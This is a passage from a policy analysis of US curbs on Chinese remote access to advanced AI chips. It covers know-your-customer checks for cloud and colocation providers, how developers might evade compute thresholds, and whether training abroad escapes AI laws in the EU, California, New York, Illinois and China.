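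China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted in restricting remote access to advanced chips (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). In June, it had responded to an earlier US step on chips by urging Washington to correct its "erroneous practices", without threatening to retaliate (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026). The stronger wording suggests that Beijing takes this rule more seriously, though it may also have been positioning itself for talks. The threat came days before a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026). As of 26 November, press reports still described the countermeasures as a threat.

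### The case for restricting remote access

The simplest argument for the rule is that a ban on selling chips achieves little if the buyer can rent the same chips. Mike Lawler, the sponsor of the Remote Access Security Act, called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in American export controls, according to Tan, a Carnegie Endowment researcher who surveyed the debate in May. Supporters also point out that the Pentagon uses the same kind of chip in automated targeting projects.

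The reply that renting gives a customer less than owning does is strong for weapons in the field but weak for training. A provider can cut off a tenant, and an autonomous weapon needs chips on board, but a tenant who has finished training can take the weights home and no longer needs the provider. The reply that individual rentals are too small to matter is hard to maintain if a cluster like INF Tech's can pretrain a model close to the frontier.

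A better objection is that the United States has reopened chip sales at the same time. In February, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) criticized the "mixed signals" of Washington licensing H200 exports to China while Congress moved to restrict cloud access. The think tank IFP (2026) estimated in March that the new policy could permit exports of up to one million chips, mostly H200s. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so a million would roughly equal ChinaTalk's estimate of all the foreign compute Chinese companies were using remotely.

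Washington could therefore let China buy about as much compute as it stops China from renting. Supporters can answer that the H200 is a generation older than the Blackwell chips Chinese developers want for training, and that one million is a maximum. But the rule would then control which chips China gets, which is a more modest aim than denying it compute.

The first weeks show that the United States can disrupt this market quickly, even in countries that have no such rule of their own, but not that the disruption will slow Chinese AI. If developers lose existing clusters after the February deadline, the effect on models should start to appear in 2027, though a late release could have other causes.

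Supporters also argue that closing the rental route strengthens America's bargaining position. The United States has used export licences in negotiations before, partly to secure Chinese rare earths (metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics). Tan observes that this leverage was declining. Beijing had been pushing its technology companies to use Chinese chips and was lukewarm about the H200, which it could be partly because those companies could rent better chips abroad. Without that option, an American offer to sell chips is more valuable to China.

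BIS still has something to offer in negotiations, because it can approve or refuse each licence. Tan's description of cloud controls as a lever that Washington can pull only once therefore seems too strong for this rule. It reflects the usual argument that a threat loses its value once a government carries it out, and that the controls would have been more useful in reserve until Chinese AI looked more dangerous. But Chinese companies now know that they can lose foreign clusters at short notice, and they will probably plan accordingly even if BIS grants licences generously. The rule will have worked as leverage if Washington obtains a concession it could not have obtained otherwise, though finding out will take months of negotiation and the result may never be public.

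### The case against it

Opponents warn that the rule will speed the growth of China's chip industry. A laboratory that cannot rent Blackwell chips has more reason to buy Huawei's and adapt its software to them, and Huawei can use the revenue to develop better chips. Supporters reply that the industry had plenty of encouragement without the rule, because Beijing was already requiring companies to use domestic chips and was reportedly considering limits on imports.

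Manufacturing capacity also limits China's chip output. IFP's million chips would have provided about four times the computing power that China could manufacture in 2026. While factories are that far behind, extra orders may lengthen waiting times more than they raise output. The important question is whether lost rentals lead to more investment in factories and equipment, and it will take years to answer. If a Chinese laboratory switched to Huawei next month, that would be weak evidence of the restriction's effect, since the laboratory might have switched anyway.

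Host countries could turn to Chinese suppliers too. Checking who owns their customers and losing Chinese tenants both cost operators money, so a Malaysian operator might eventually prefer chips that come without American conditions. Tan cites a forecast that Southeast Asia's colocation market will grow 42% faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years. A change of supplier there could therefore matter commercially, and it could also spread Chinese technical standards.

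China currently has too few AI chips to export many, so host countries are unlikely to switch to Chinese chips in the short term. Events in November fit this: Malaysia told its data centres to comply, Singapore offered to help with checks, and operators with spare capacity looked for American and European tenants. But these choices reflect how much the region depends on American chips today, and are poor evidence of what a government would do in 2030 if it had a good Chinese alternative.

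Most of the evidence from the first weeks is about lost sales. The halted shipments and the $12.58 billion are signs of disruption, but the losses differ a lot between companies. Nvidia can probably sell the same chips elsewhere as long as new orders take six months or more to arrive. A neocloud that borrowed money to build a cluster for one Chinese tenant is in much more trouble. American cloud providers may lose Chinese customers, but their exemption gives them an advantage over local firms in the five listed countries.

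Nvidia also argues that, in the longer term, broad access to American compute keeps foreign developers tied to American technology. Supporters of the rule worry about American model developers. They argue that cheap rented compute helps Chinese competitors catch up with OpenAI or Anthropic and win their foreign customers. A government can't fully satisfy both chip sellers and model developers, because the sellers' Chinese customers are the developers' competitors. Changes in chip sales will show up in quarterly accounts, but market share in AI models will take longer to change and depends on much besides compute.

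Retaliation is the risk with the clearest precedent. In 2025 the United States extended its export controls to the majority-owned subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China responded with sweeping restrictions on rare earth exports, though American tariffs were part of the reason. The two sides then suspended these measures under a one-year truce. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, according to Tan, and the American defence industry needs them. Supporters of the restriction can reasonably argue that the United States should accept some damage from retaliation, because giving way to the threat would let Beijing veto any export control. So far China has issued only a warning, but it could act within weeks or wait until BIS refuses its first important licence.

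The last objection is that the US government will know less about what Chinese developers are doing. If a Chinese laboratory moves its training from an American company's cloud to a cluster in China, American intelligence agencies can no longer get information about that training from the cloud provider.

The value of this information depends on who the provider was. Many of the reported rentals were from Asian companies, which American agencies have less legal power over. The agencies might learn more under the rule if BIS approves rentals on condition that providers report on them. Chinese companies could also move to data centres inside the United States, where the rule probably doesn't apply and American agencies have the most access. Tan expected that restricting only foreign data centres would push some Chinese companies there. Public evidence may eventually show where the companies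 went, but only people with security clearances can judge what the agencies learned from the old arrangement.

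## What must a cloud provider know about its customers, and what can it find out?

A cloud provider can normally tell who is paying, how many chips they use and for how long, but not what program they run or what data they feed it. The law has required little of this information. The United States proposed identity checks for foreign cloud customers in 2024 but apparently never adopted them. The remote access rule now makes it risky for a provider not to know who owns a large customer.

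### Know-your-customer checks in banking

Banks have checked their customers for decades, mainly to stop money laundering and terrorist financing. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim list the American requirements in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. A bank must identify each customer, assess the risks and look more closely at those who seem risky. It must also identify the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the customer. After opening an account, it must keep monitoring it and report suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury.

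Regulators did not enforce these reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers broke large sums into smaller ones across several days or accounts. This practice, called structuring, later became a crime in itself.

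### The same steps for compute

Identifying the customer is the easiest of banks' customer checks to transfer to cloud providers. A company that rents thousands of chips has a bank account, so it has already collected most of the documents a cloud provider would ask for. Egan and Heim expect that providers could easily obtain these documents and check them against government registers, using staff or methods from the financial sector.

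Identifying a customer's real owner is as hard for a cloud provider as for a bank, because a shell company can rent chips as easily as it can open an account.

Monitoring differs more. A bank sees the amount of each payment and usually who is at the other end, whereas a cloud provider sees machines running. Egan and Heim suggest several warning signs that do not require looking at the customer's data:

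- The customer asks for much more compute than developers typically use for leading models.
- Nobody can explain where its money comes from.
- Large amounts of data flow to or from a country of concern.
- The customer said it would run finished models, but its usage looks like training.

Most of these signs have innocent explanations. A well-funded start-up may want an unusually large cluster, and a company with an office in Shanghai will send data there. Decades of court cases and feedback from regulators have helped banks tell suspicious payments from merely unusual ones, but cloud providers have much less experience recognizing illicit training runs.

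The last step, reporting, needs someone to receive the reports. FinCEN receives banks' reports and acts as regulator, investigator and intelligence unit. Egan and Heim wanted the Commerce Department to build a similar capacity for compute.

### The 2021 order and the 2024 proposal

On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Commerce Department to propose rules that would require American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. This first American attempt at such rules was a response to foreign hackers who rented American servers, and had little to do with AI. The hackers could attack from one server and move to another before investigators obtained the first server's records. They often rented through foreign resellers that might not record who they were.

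Commerce asked for comments that September and received 21. The comments showed that providers knew little about their customers. Companies had no common standard for what to collect, though they normally asked for an email address and a payment method. Some commenters doubted that checks would work at all, since skilled attackers know how to avoid them.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI added that American providers would have to make foreign resellers verify their customers too, and would have to report foreign customers who trained certain large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined both orders in one proposed rule.

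Under the proposal, each provider would write its own customer identification programme. It would collect every customer's name, address, email address, telephone number and source of payment, and the IP addresses used to access the account. It would also have to verify foreign customers' information well enough to form a "reasonable belief" about who they were. Commerce left out national identification numbers because it thought verifying them would be too burdensome.

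The same checks would also apply to beneficial owners, which the proposal defined as individuals who exercise substantial control over the customer or hold at least 25% of it. A provider that could not verify someone would need a plan for refusing, monitoring or closing the account. Providers would have to keep records for two years after the customer last used or closed the account, and certify to Commerce every year that their programmes were up to date. The certification would include how often verification had failed.

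Under the proposal, a provider would have a separate duty to report when it knew that a transaction could allow a foreign customer to train a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would identify the customer and disclose the existence of the training run. The proposal defined knowledge much as export law does, so a provider could not avoid reporting by ignoring obvious signs.

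Commerce did not put a number on "large" in the proposal, but planned to publish the technical conditions separately and update them as technology changed. The 2023 order used 10<sup>26</sup> operations as a provisional threshold. A provider can estimate whether a customer is near that threshold, but would have much more trouble judging whether the finished model could help with cyberattacks, because that depends on what the customer trains it to do.

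The proposal's main weakness in covering the rentals in Southeast Asia and Japan was its definition of an American provider. The Bureau of Industry and Security excluded foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies after commenters argued that including them would go beyond the 2021 order. The proposal would have covered foreign companies only if they resold American cloud products, so it would not have applied to a Malaysian company renting out its own Nvidia servers, even to a customer in Beijing. It also required neither verification nor training reports for purely domestic customers, such as an American developer renting from an American provider.

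### Where the order and the proposal stand now

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. Trump had already removed half of the proposal's legal basis in January 2025, when he revoked Biden's AI order and with it the instruction to collect reports on foreign training runs.

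The identity checks had a separate legal basis in Trump's 2021 order, so Commerce could in principle finish that half of the rule without the AI provisions. It is unclear whether it still plans to. Verifying customers' names and owners would help a provider comply with the remote access rule, but the government would learn less than it would have from training reports.

### What the remote access rule demands

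The November 2026 rule indirectly requires customer checks. Whether a supplier needs a licence can depend on where a customer's ultimate parent is headquartered, so suppliers and data centres have to find out where that is.

The Bureau of Industry and Security expects suppliers to check who controls a customer as well as who owns it, so finding the parent company's headquarters is not enough. If a Chinese investor appoints the directors of a Singaporean firm that has no parent, the supplier is supposed to identify the investor and decide what the connection means.

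In separate guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security advises companies to check the ownership structure and incorporation date of new customers that use advanced chips. It advises particular attention to customers founded after October 2022, when the United States introduced its first broad controls on AI chips. The agency also treats it as a red flag if a cloud company cannot or will not affirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

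An incorporation date is easy to check but is weak evidence on its own. Many neoclouds are only a few years old because the business is new, so the date can't distinguish a front company from an honest start-up if both were founded in 2023. The affirmation about users is more useful because it gives the seller a specific statement to rely on, and a false statement could later be evidence of wrongdoing.

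In practice, a server maker asks the data centre about its customers, and the data centre asks those customers about their owners and any companies they sublet to. Each company's compliance depends on the honesty of the next, so it makes sense that Morrison Foerster advises data-centre operators and cloud providers to review their supply-chain contracts as well as their customer checks.

Data centres faced similar expectations before November. In February 2026 Morgan Lewis described checks proportionate to risk as a condition of access to controlled American hardware. The new rule makes the consequences of a mistake worse, especially for companies that need to keep buying chips.

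### Duties in the EU, Malaysia and Singapore

The European Union's AI Act places its duties for powerful models on their developers. A developer must notify the European Commission when a model passes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but the Act does not require cloud providers to check who the developer is. Heim and colleagues criticised both the Act and the 2023 American order for lacking practical ways to detect violations, such as random inspections.

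Heim and colleagues note that the EU requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their electricity use, installed power and data traffic, among other figures. At about 1.5 kilowatts per Blackwell chip, 500 kilowatts is enough for only a few hundred chips, so the threshold covers every data centre that could host serious training. But the figures describe the whole site. An official could see that a building used 20 megawatts without learning whether one AI developer or a hundred ordinary businesses had used that power.

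In November, Malaysia was considering a data-centre law that, as its trade minister described it, would give the government better information about operators than about their tenants. Singapore has offered to help with American checks, but by early December it had not announced a general requirement for cloud providers to identify AI developers.

### Who would report what under the academic proposals

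Egan and Heim published their proposal in October 2023, before there was even a draft of the American rule on foreign customers. Their proposal would leave ordinary cloud users alone and apply only once total compute reached a threshold. They suggested the amount needed for leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, which by one estimate cost $50 million to train. Government and industry would review the threshold regularly.

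Above that threshold, a provider would collect far more than Commerce later proposed. It would collect the customer's registration documents and the names, birth dates, nationalities, home addresses and government identification numbers of key staff and all beneficial owners. The customer would also explain in general terms what it planned to do with the compute and name anyone it planned to sublet to. The provider would keep most of this information to itself and report to Commerce only on customers that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government.

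Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud use. They pointed out that a government cannot recall a chip after export, but a cloud provider can measure a customer's use and cut it off at any time. They wanted the government to require licences for large rentals to companies on the Entity List, the American trade blacklist, while it learned what other Chinese customers were doing. The remote access rule is much broader because it applies to Chinese companies whether or not they are on that list.

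In 2024, Heim and colleagues described four jobs that compute providers could do for AI regulators. A provider could secure models against theft, keep records of who uses its machines, verify what customers report, and enforce the rules by restricting access. Governments already use private companies in this way. Airlines, for example, check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them.

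The most important addition is verifying how much compute customers use. Suppose a developer must notify the government before training a model above a certain size. The developer would also tell its provider how much compute it planned to use, and the provider would compare this with the actual amount. If the amounts differed, the provider could ask for an explanation and refer a serious case to the regulator. It might find that the developer had trained several small models instead of one large one.

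A provider could also ask for proof of notification, or of any required approval, before releasing enough chips for the run. If a problem arose later, the provider could slow the job or cut off the customer. Heim and colleagues would keep verification separate from enforcement, since a regulator may want to act on outside intelligence or respond to a breach with something milder than disconnection.

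They also wanted the checks to cover domestic customers and companies that train on their own chips. Otherwise a large technology company could avoid the checks by treating its AI laboratory as an internal user instead of a customer. But such a company would be checking itself, and an independent neocloud also has a conflict of interest if one tenant provides most of its revenue. A regulator would therefore need its own ways to test what providers report.

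| Scheme | Customers it concerns | Threshold | What the government receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce's 2024 proposal | Foreign customers of American providers and their foreign resellers | None for identity checks; technical conditions to follow for training reports | Yearly certificates, and reports on certain large training runs |
| Egan and Heim | Any customer above the threshold | Compute used for leading models | Reports on customers that match a high-risk profile |
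| Heim and colleagues | Domestic and foreign developers, including in-house users | Compute used for frontier models | Records on request, and referrals of suspected breaches |
| Remote access rule | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China and certain other countries | 12,000,000 TPP | Licence applications |

### What a provider can see

Much of the useful information is already in the provider's order forms and bills. A customer that wants to train a large model has to specify the type and number of chips and how to connect them. The provider then charges by the hour. Egan and Heim argue that a scheme could use this information without access to the customer's code or data.

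A colocation operator can find out less than a cloud provider, because someone else owns the servers. It may know only who rents the space, how much electricity the servers use and how much data passes through any network connection it supplies.

| Information | Cloud provider | Colocation operator |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Yes | Yes, for the space and power |
| Number and type of chips | Yes | Only from the contract or an inspection |
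| Hours of use | Yes | Roughly, from electricity use |
| Connections between chips | Yes | Only from the contract or an inspection |
| Program, data and model weights | Normally no | No |
| Purpose | Only what the customer states | Only what the customer states |

A provider can also calculate the maximum size of a training run from billing records, by multiplying chip-hours by 3,600 seconds and by the chip's peak speed. A customer that rents 2,300 Blackwell chips would need at least about 22 days to pass 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, even if every chip ran perfectly. At a more realistic 40% of peak speed, it would take 56 days. A provider that began its checks on day 22 would therefore be early for most customers, and would not need to know how efficiently their software ran. Peak speed doubles in 8-bit arithmetic, so a cautious provider would start after 11 days.

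This calculation gives an upper limit on how much training a customer could have done, but it does not show that the customer did any. The customer could have used the same chips during that time to run a model that answers users' questions.

Heim and colleagues assessed which tasks providers could do with existing methods. They judged it feasible to measure compute for large pretraining and inference workloads, and likely feasible to verify identity if the provider was rigorous enough. Providers could not check the training data or confirm that a customer had run a particular safety test without looking directly at the customer's code or data.

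That last limit is partly a choice, which Tan attributes in part to customers' privacy. Some providers are making it harder for themselves to monitor workloads by selling "confidential computing", in which special hardware keeps a customer's data encrypted or isolated even while the chip is working on it, so the provider's staff cannot read it.

The same technology might eventually help regulators. Heim and colleagues suggest it could let a customer prove a specific fact about its workload, such as which dataset it used, without revealing the rest. Providers would need more research and development to offer this for frontier training.

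### Telling training from other work

Training and inference both need a lot of compute but tend to use it differently. In pretraining, thousands of chips work on one job for weeks and constantly exchange results. Their power use stays high except when engineers save a copy of the model or restart after a fault. A service answering users' questions can divide its chips into many small groups, and its load rises and falls with demand. It also continually sends answers out to users.

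A provider could look for these patterns in network traffic and electricity use without reading the content. Heim and colleagues considered it "likely feasible" to detect large pretraining and inference workloads this way. That is an engineering judgement about what providers could develop, and it does not establish how often a working detector would be wrong.

Error rates matter because reportable training runs are rare. Suppose a regulator examines 1,000 large rentals, 20 of which involve a run above the threshold. A test that catches 95% of those runs and wrongly flags 5% of the other rentals would produce 19 correct alerts and 49 false ones. A small team could follow up 68 cases. If the regulator applied the same test to a million ordinary cloud accounts, it would get about 50,000 false alerts. The regulator therefore has a strong reason to apply a size threshold first and analyse usage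 patterns only above it.

The 2024 rating also applies better to pretraining than to reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time generating answers before its weights are updated, and this can look like inference. As developers put more compute into reinforcement learning, a detector built to recognise pretraining would miss more of their work. Fine-tuning is even harder to detect because it needs so little compute.

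Some customers will also try to pass as a different kind of customer. Heim and colleagues list resistance to evasion among the unsolved problems, so a test on cooperative customers would give overly favourable results. A provider could ask customers it suspects to explain themselves, as banks do, but it would still have to decide whether to believe them.

The remote access rule's exception for recommender systems is hard to check for a similar reason, because training a recommender can look from the outside much like training a language model.

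### Hidden owners

Tan warns that anonymous shell companies can hide who benefits from a rental, and that virtual private networks can disguise where users connect from. Because of these networks, an internet address is weak evidence of nationality. It can support other evidence, but an address that raises no suspicion is not a reason for reassurance.

An accurate ownership chart can still fail to show who controls a company. Under a 25% test, a company with five equal shareholders has no beneficial owner based on shares alone. This is why Commerce used a second test for substantial control, as did Egan and Heim. That test can identify someone who directs a company without owning much of it, but it requires judgement, and two careful providers could reach different conclusions about the same customer. The dispute over whether Megaspeed bought chips for itself or for Alibaba shows that contracts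 and advance payments can matter as much as shares.

Public registers would help providers find out who controls a customer. A FinCEN rule due to start in January 2024 would have made companies registered in the United States report who controls them. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted American companies, which removed most of the register's value for this purpose. A provider can still ask who supplied the customer's money and refuse to continue if the answer is unclear, as Egan and Heim suggest.

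### Resellers

Each reseller between the server owner and the user makes the user harder to identify, and the resellers may be in countries with different laws.

In 2024, Commerce proposed that American providers pass the duty to check customers' identities on to their foreign resellers by contract. A provider could have kept a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran its own identity checks to the same standard. The provider would have had ten days to supply a copy of the reseller's identity-check programme if Commerce asked for it, and 30 days to end the relationship if there was evidence that the reseller had failed to run the programme.

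This could work well while resellers depend on a few large American companies, because losing access would ruin them. It is weaker if a reseller can switch to a provider that doesn't ask about its customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security red flag about cloud companies' users applies earlier in the supply chain, where it can make a seller hesitate before shipping the chips. The seller has less power over a neocloud once the neocloud has its servers.

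### Colocation

Customer checks written for cloud providers may not cover colocation, in which a tenant puts its own servers in someone else's data center. The 2024 proposal covered services in which the customer does not control most of the underlying hardware. A colocation tenant controls its own servers, so the data center operator would probably have fallen outside the definition.

One remedy is to put duties on several companies at once. The server seller would identify the buyer, and the data centre's landlord would confirm that the servers had arrived and stayed there. Egan and Heim left open the possibility of defining "compute provider" broadly enough to include hardware suppliers and companies using their own chips. The remote access rule already covers suppliers as well as the owners and operators of data centres.

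The landlord could also use the electricity meter to check whether a tenant's power use fits its stated business. At 1.5 kilowatts a chip, 2,300 Blackwell chips draw about 3.5 megawatts, which is hard to explain for a tenant that claims to host company websites. Electricity use cannot identify the tenant's own customers, so the owner of the servers would still have to identify them.

### Several providers

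A developer could stay below a compute threshold at each provider by splitting its work among several, much as people split cash deposits to avoid bank reporting requirements, a practice called structuring. If a developer used 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at each of three companies, its total would be 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. That exceeds a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>, but each provider would see only its own share, which is well below it.

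Structuring, or splitting a transaction to stay under a reporting threshold, is harder with compute than with money. Ten deposits of $9,000 are worth as much as one of $90,000, but training a model across separate sites may be slow if the connections between them are poor. The possible slowdown discourages splitting but does not prevent it, particularly for stages of development that do not need all the chips at once.

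Egan and Heim propose that providers share information about customers that buy from several of them, but competition law may restrict what rivals can tell each other. They therefore asked the US government to publish guidance on what sharing it would allow. Heim and colleagues suggest standard reports that can be combined across providers. If each provider sent its figures to a regulator, competitors would not need to see one another's customer lists.

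Even a correct total would not show whether the developer in the example trained one model of 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP or three smaller ones, and only the first would cross a threshold that applies to a single run. To find out, the regulator would have to ask the developer for its records. Combined figures also help only if the customer's name is the same everywhere, so a developer with hidden subsidiaries could evade both checks.

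### What the checks cost in money

Customer checks could be expensive, judging by banking. Egan and Heim cite estimates that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial-crime rules in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. Egan and Heim expected checks on compute customers to cost far less, because a high threshold would affect only a few customers of a few large providers.

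That argument is reasonable for a scheme limited to the largest rentals. At about $7 per chip-hour, the 334 Blackwell chips that exceed the remote access rule's threshold cost about $20 million a year to rent. A provider can afford a thorough background check on a customer paying that much. The argument will weaken if the threshold stays at the level of GPT-4, because many more developers can now afford a training run of that size.

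The 2024 proposal would have cost more per dollar of business because it also applied to small accounts. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that it could affect 25 to 1,837 companies. The lower figure is for the main American cloud providers, and the upper one also includes every telecommunications reseller in the country. Most of those resellers probably did not resell cloud services, and 99% of them had 500 employees or fewer.

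Blank Rome, a law firm, observed that the proposal would impose bank-like duties on an industry not used to them, and that companies would need significant resources to comply. The i2Coalition, a trade association that filed *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), represents mostly small and medium-sized firms. Large cloud companies can spread the cost of a compliance department over many customers, so a poorly designed scheme could strengthen them against smaller rivals. Commerce proposed letting American resellers use their suppliers' identity programmes, which would have reduced that problem.

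Some costs would be sales lost by American companies. Commenters told Commerce in 2021 that foreign customers might move to providers outside the United States. The government would also know less about any customers who moved.

### What they cost in privacy

Identity checks create a new store of sensitive records. Egan and Heim's list includes home addresses and identification numbers, which would be valuable to thieves and foreign intelligence services. The proposed rule would have required providers to secure the records and limit access to employees who needed them. A shorter list, such as the one Commerce chose, reduces the damage from a leak but makes false identities easier to use.

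Reports on training runs also raise a commercial problem, because the existence, start date and size of a large run can reveal a developer's plans. A foreign developer may not trust the US government with that information. Heim and colleagues would limit routine reports to high-level figures and keep the details with the provider unless an investigation required them. This protects honest customers better than continuous inspection, but a regulator would depend on the provider to notice problems.

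More intrusive monitoring would meet resistance. Egan and Heim cite the FBI's 2016 dispute with Apple over access to a locked iPhone as a sign of how strongly technology companies and the public defend privacy. Reading customers' code would give providers better evidence of what the compute is for, but it would also expose trade secrets, and fear of such exposure already makes some developers reluctant to rent.

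### Who would enforce them

Financial regulators had considerably more resources than anyone now checking compute. The 2024 US budget allocated $229 million to FinCEN, including funds for 350 staff. Banks in other countries follow common standards from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that also publishes a list of countries with weak safeguards.

BIS has to check compute rentals on top of its existing work. Tan cites assessments by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that found BIS was already stretched thin enforcing controls on physical hardware. Much of the work would therefore fall to cloud providers, which lose revenue whenever they turn a customer away.

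Tan suggests concentrating the effort by starting with strict checks on companies on the Entity List and their affiliates. Any of them that rented more than a set amount of compute would face a compliance audit, and BIS would review licence applications only for clusters large enough to train frontier-scale models. This would save staff time but find few developers that had hidden their links to a listed company.

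## Could a developer escape a home licence by training on a foreign cloud?

Training abroad would exempt a developer from a home licence only if the licence requirement were limited to training done in the home country. None of the main AI laws and bills is clearly that narrow. They mostly depend on who trained the model or where the developer offers it, and renting chips in another country changes neither. A developer could still break the law from abroad and hope to avoid detection, and even a law that everyone obeyed might not cover some models.

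### No government yet requires permission to train

No government appears to require developers to get permission before they train a large general-purpose model. The laws now in force require them to publish documents, notify officials or register, and a developer can start training without waiting for an answer. The American remote access rule can prevent a training run by keeping chips from a Chinese cloud customer, but it licenses the supply of hardware rather than training.

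California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Analysts for the California State Assembly called this approach "very light-touch". An earlier bill, SB 1047, came closer to a condition on training. The same analysts noted that it would have required developers to put safety protocols in place before starting a run. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. Even under SB 1047, developers would have written their own protocols and begun training without official approval.

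New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to BillTrack50, large developers will have to file disclosure statements with a state office and help pay the office's costs, which amounts to registration. In the European Union, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or of learning that it will. China requires something closer to a licence, but only to launch a public service, not to train a model.

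The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further and in effect require a licence for frontier AI. It would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department, as Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

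Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would ban only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI.

No developer has yet needed a licence to train an AI model, so the best available evidence is the wording of existing laws and the experience of Chinese firms that trained abroad while subject to other rules at home.

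### What the laws cover

Under Article 2 of the EU's AI Act, the rules for general-purpose models apply to anyone who places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A French developer that trains in Malaysia and sells in France therefore has the same duties as one that trains in Lyon. Recital 106 explicitly states that a provider should meet the EU's copyright policy requirements wherever it trained the model.

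A developer might instead keep its model out of Europe and let another company use it there. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, that company takes on the developer's duties if the developer has clearly excluded the EU market and the company builds the model into a product for sale there.

SB 53 applies to developers that have "trained, or initiated the training of" a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that this definition is meant to single out the most resource-intensive developers. The definition does not depend on where the chips are, and the word "initiated" makes it hard for a company to argue that its cloud provider did the training.

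California courts generally presume that a state law regulates conduct within the state, which limits the law's reach. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* suggests that SB 53 may apply outside California, but a wiki is weak authority, and courts would have to settle the question. The uncertainty matters much less for a San Francisco company that plans and directs a training run abroad from its own office than for a London company with no Californian business.

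New York's law applies only to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate "in whole or in part in New York", according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. A developer that trains a model in Malaysia but offers it to New Yorkers has still deployed it in New York. If its engineers direct the training from Manhattan, it has arguably also developed the model partly in New York. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says this narrower scope may help the law survive legal challenges.

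A small foreign subsidiary would not help a large company avoid New York's heavier duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that these duties depend on annual revenue of $500 million, a test that replaced one based on compute. The test includes the revenue of affiliates, which the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines as companies under common control. According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only use or host other developers' models are not frontier developers, so a cloud provider does not become responsible for its tenant's model.

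Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). It is unclear whether the law has a territorial limit like New York's. In principle, audits should work well for foreign training, because the developer should have records of the run at home even if the chips are in Johor.

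Congress could override all three state laws. DWT notes that President Trump's national AI framework calls for federal law to override state rules, including those on "AI development".

The federal ban that Sanders and Casar propose would cover several parts of an offshore run. No person could "develop, possess, fund, or deploy" a system with any of six listed warning signs, such as the capacity to automate AI research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). If a Californian company trained such a system in Malaysia and a court decided that the development took place abroad, the company could still have broken the law by paying for the run from California or by bringing the weights home.

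The separate pause on advanced AI is less certain to apply abroad. The sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says the bill would penalize anyone who tries to "violate or circumvent" the pauses and prohibitions, and renting foreign chips to continue a paused project looks like circumvention. But American courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, as the Supreme Court confirmed in RJR Nabisco v. European Community (2016). Congress could remove the doubt by stating that the pause covers American companies wherever they train. For foreign developers, the sponsors rely on export controls and international agreements.

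| Law or bill | Main requirement | Trigger | Would training abroad avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model rules | Documentation; notification and risk management for the largest models | Placing the model on the EU market | No |
| California, SB 53 | Published safety framework and incident reports | Training, or starting to train, a model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | No for a Californian company; uncertain for one with no ties to the state |
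| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California's, plus registration | Developing, deploying or operating the model at least partly in New York | Only if the developer also keeps its other work on the model, and the model itself, out of New York |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Being a large frontier developer; territorial limit unclear | Unclear |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (proposed) | Pause, then a charter; ban on systems with listed traits | Developing or selling advanced AI; also possessing or funding a banned system | Probably not for an American company |
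| China, generative AI measures | Security assessment and registration | Offering a service to the public in China | No |

### Did training abroad free Chinese developers from Chinese rules?

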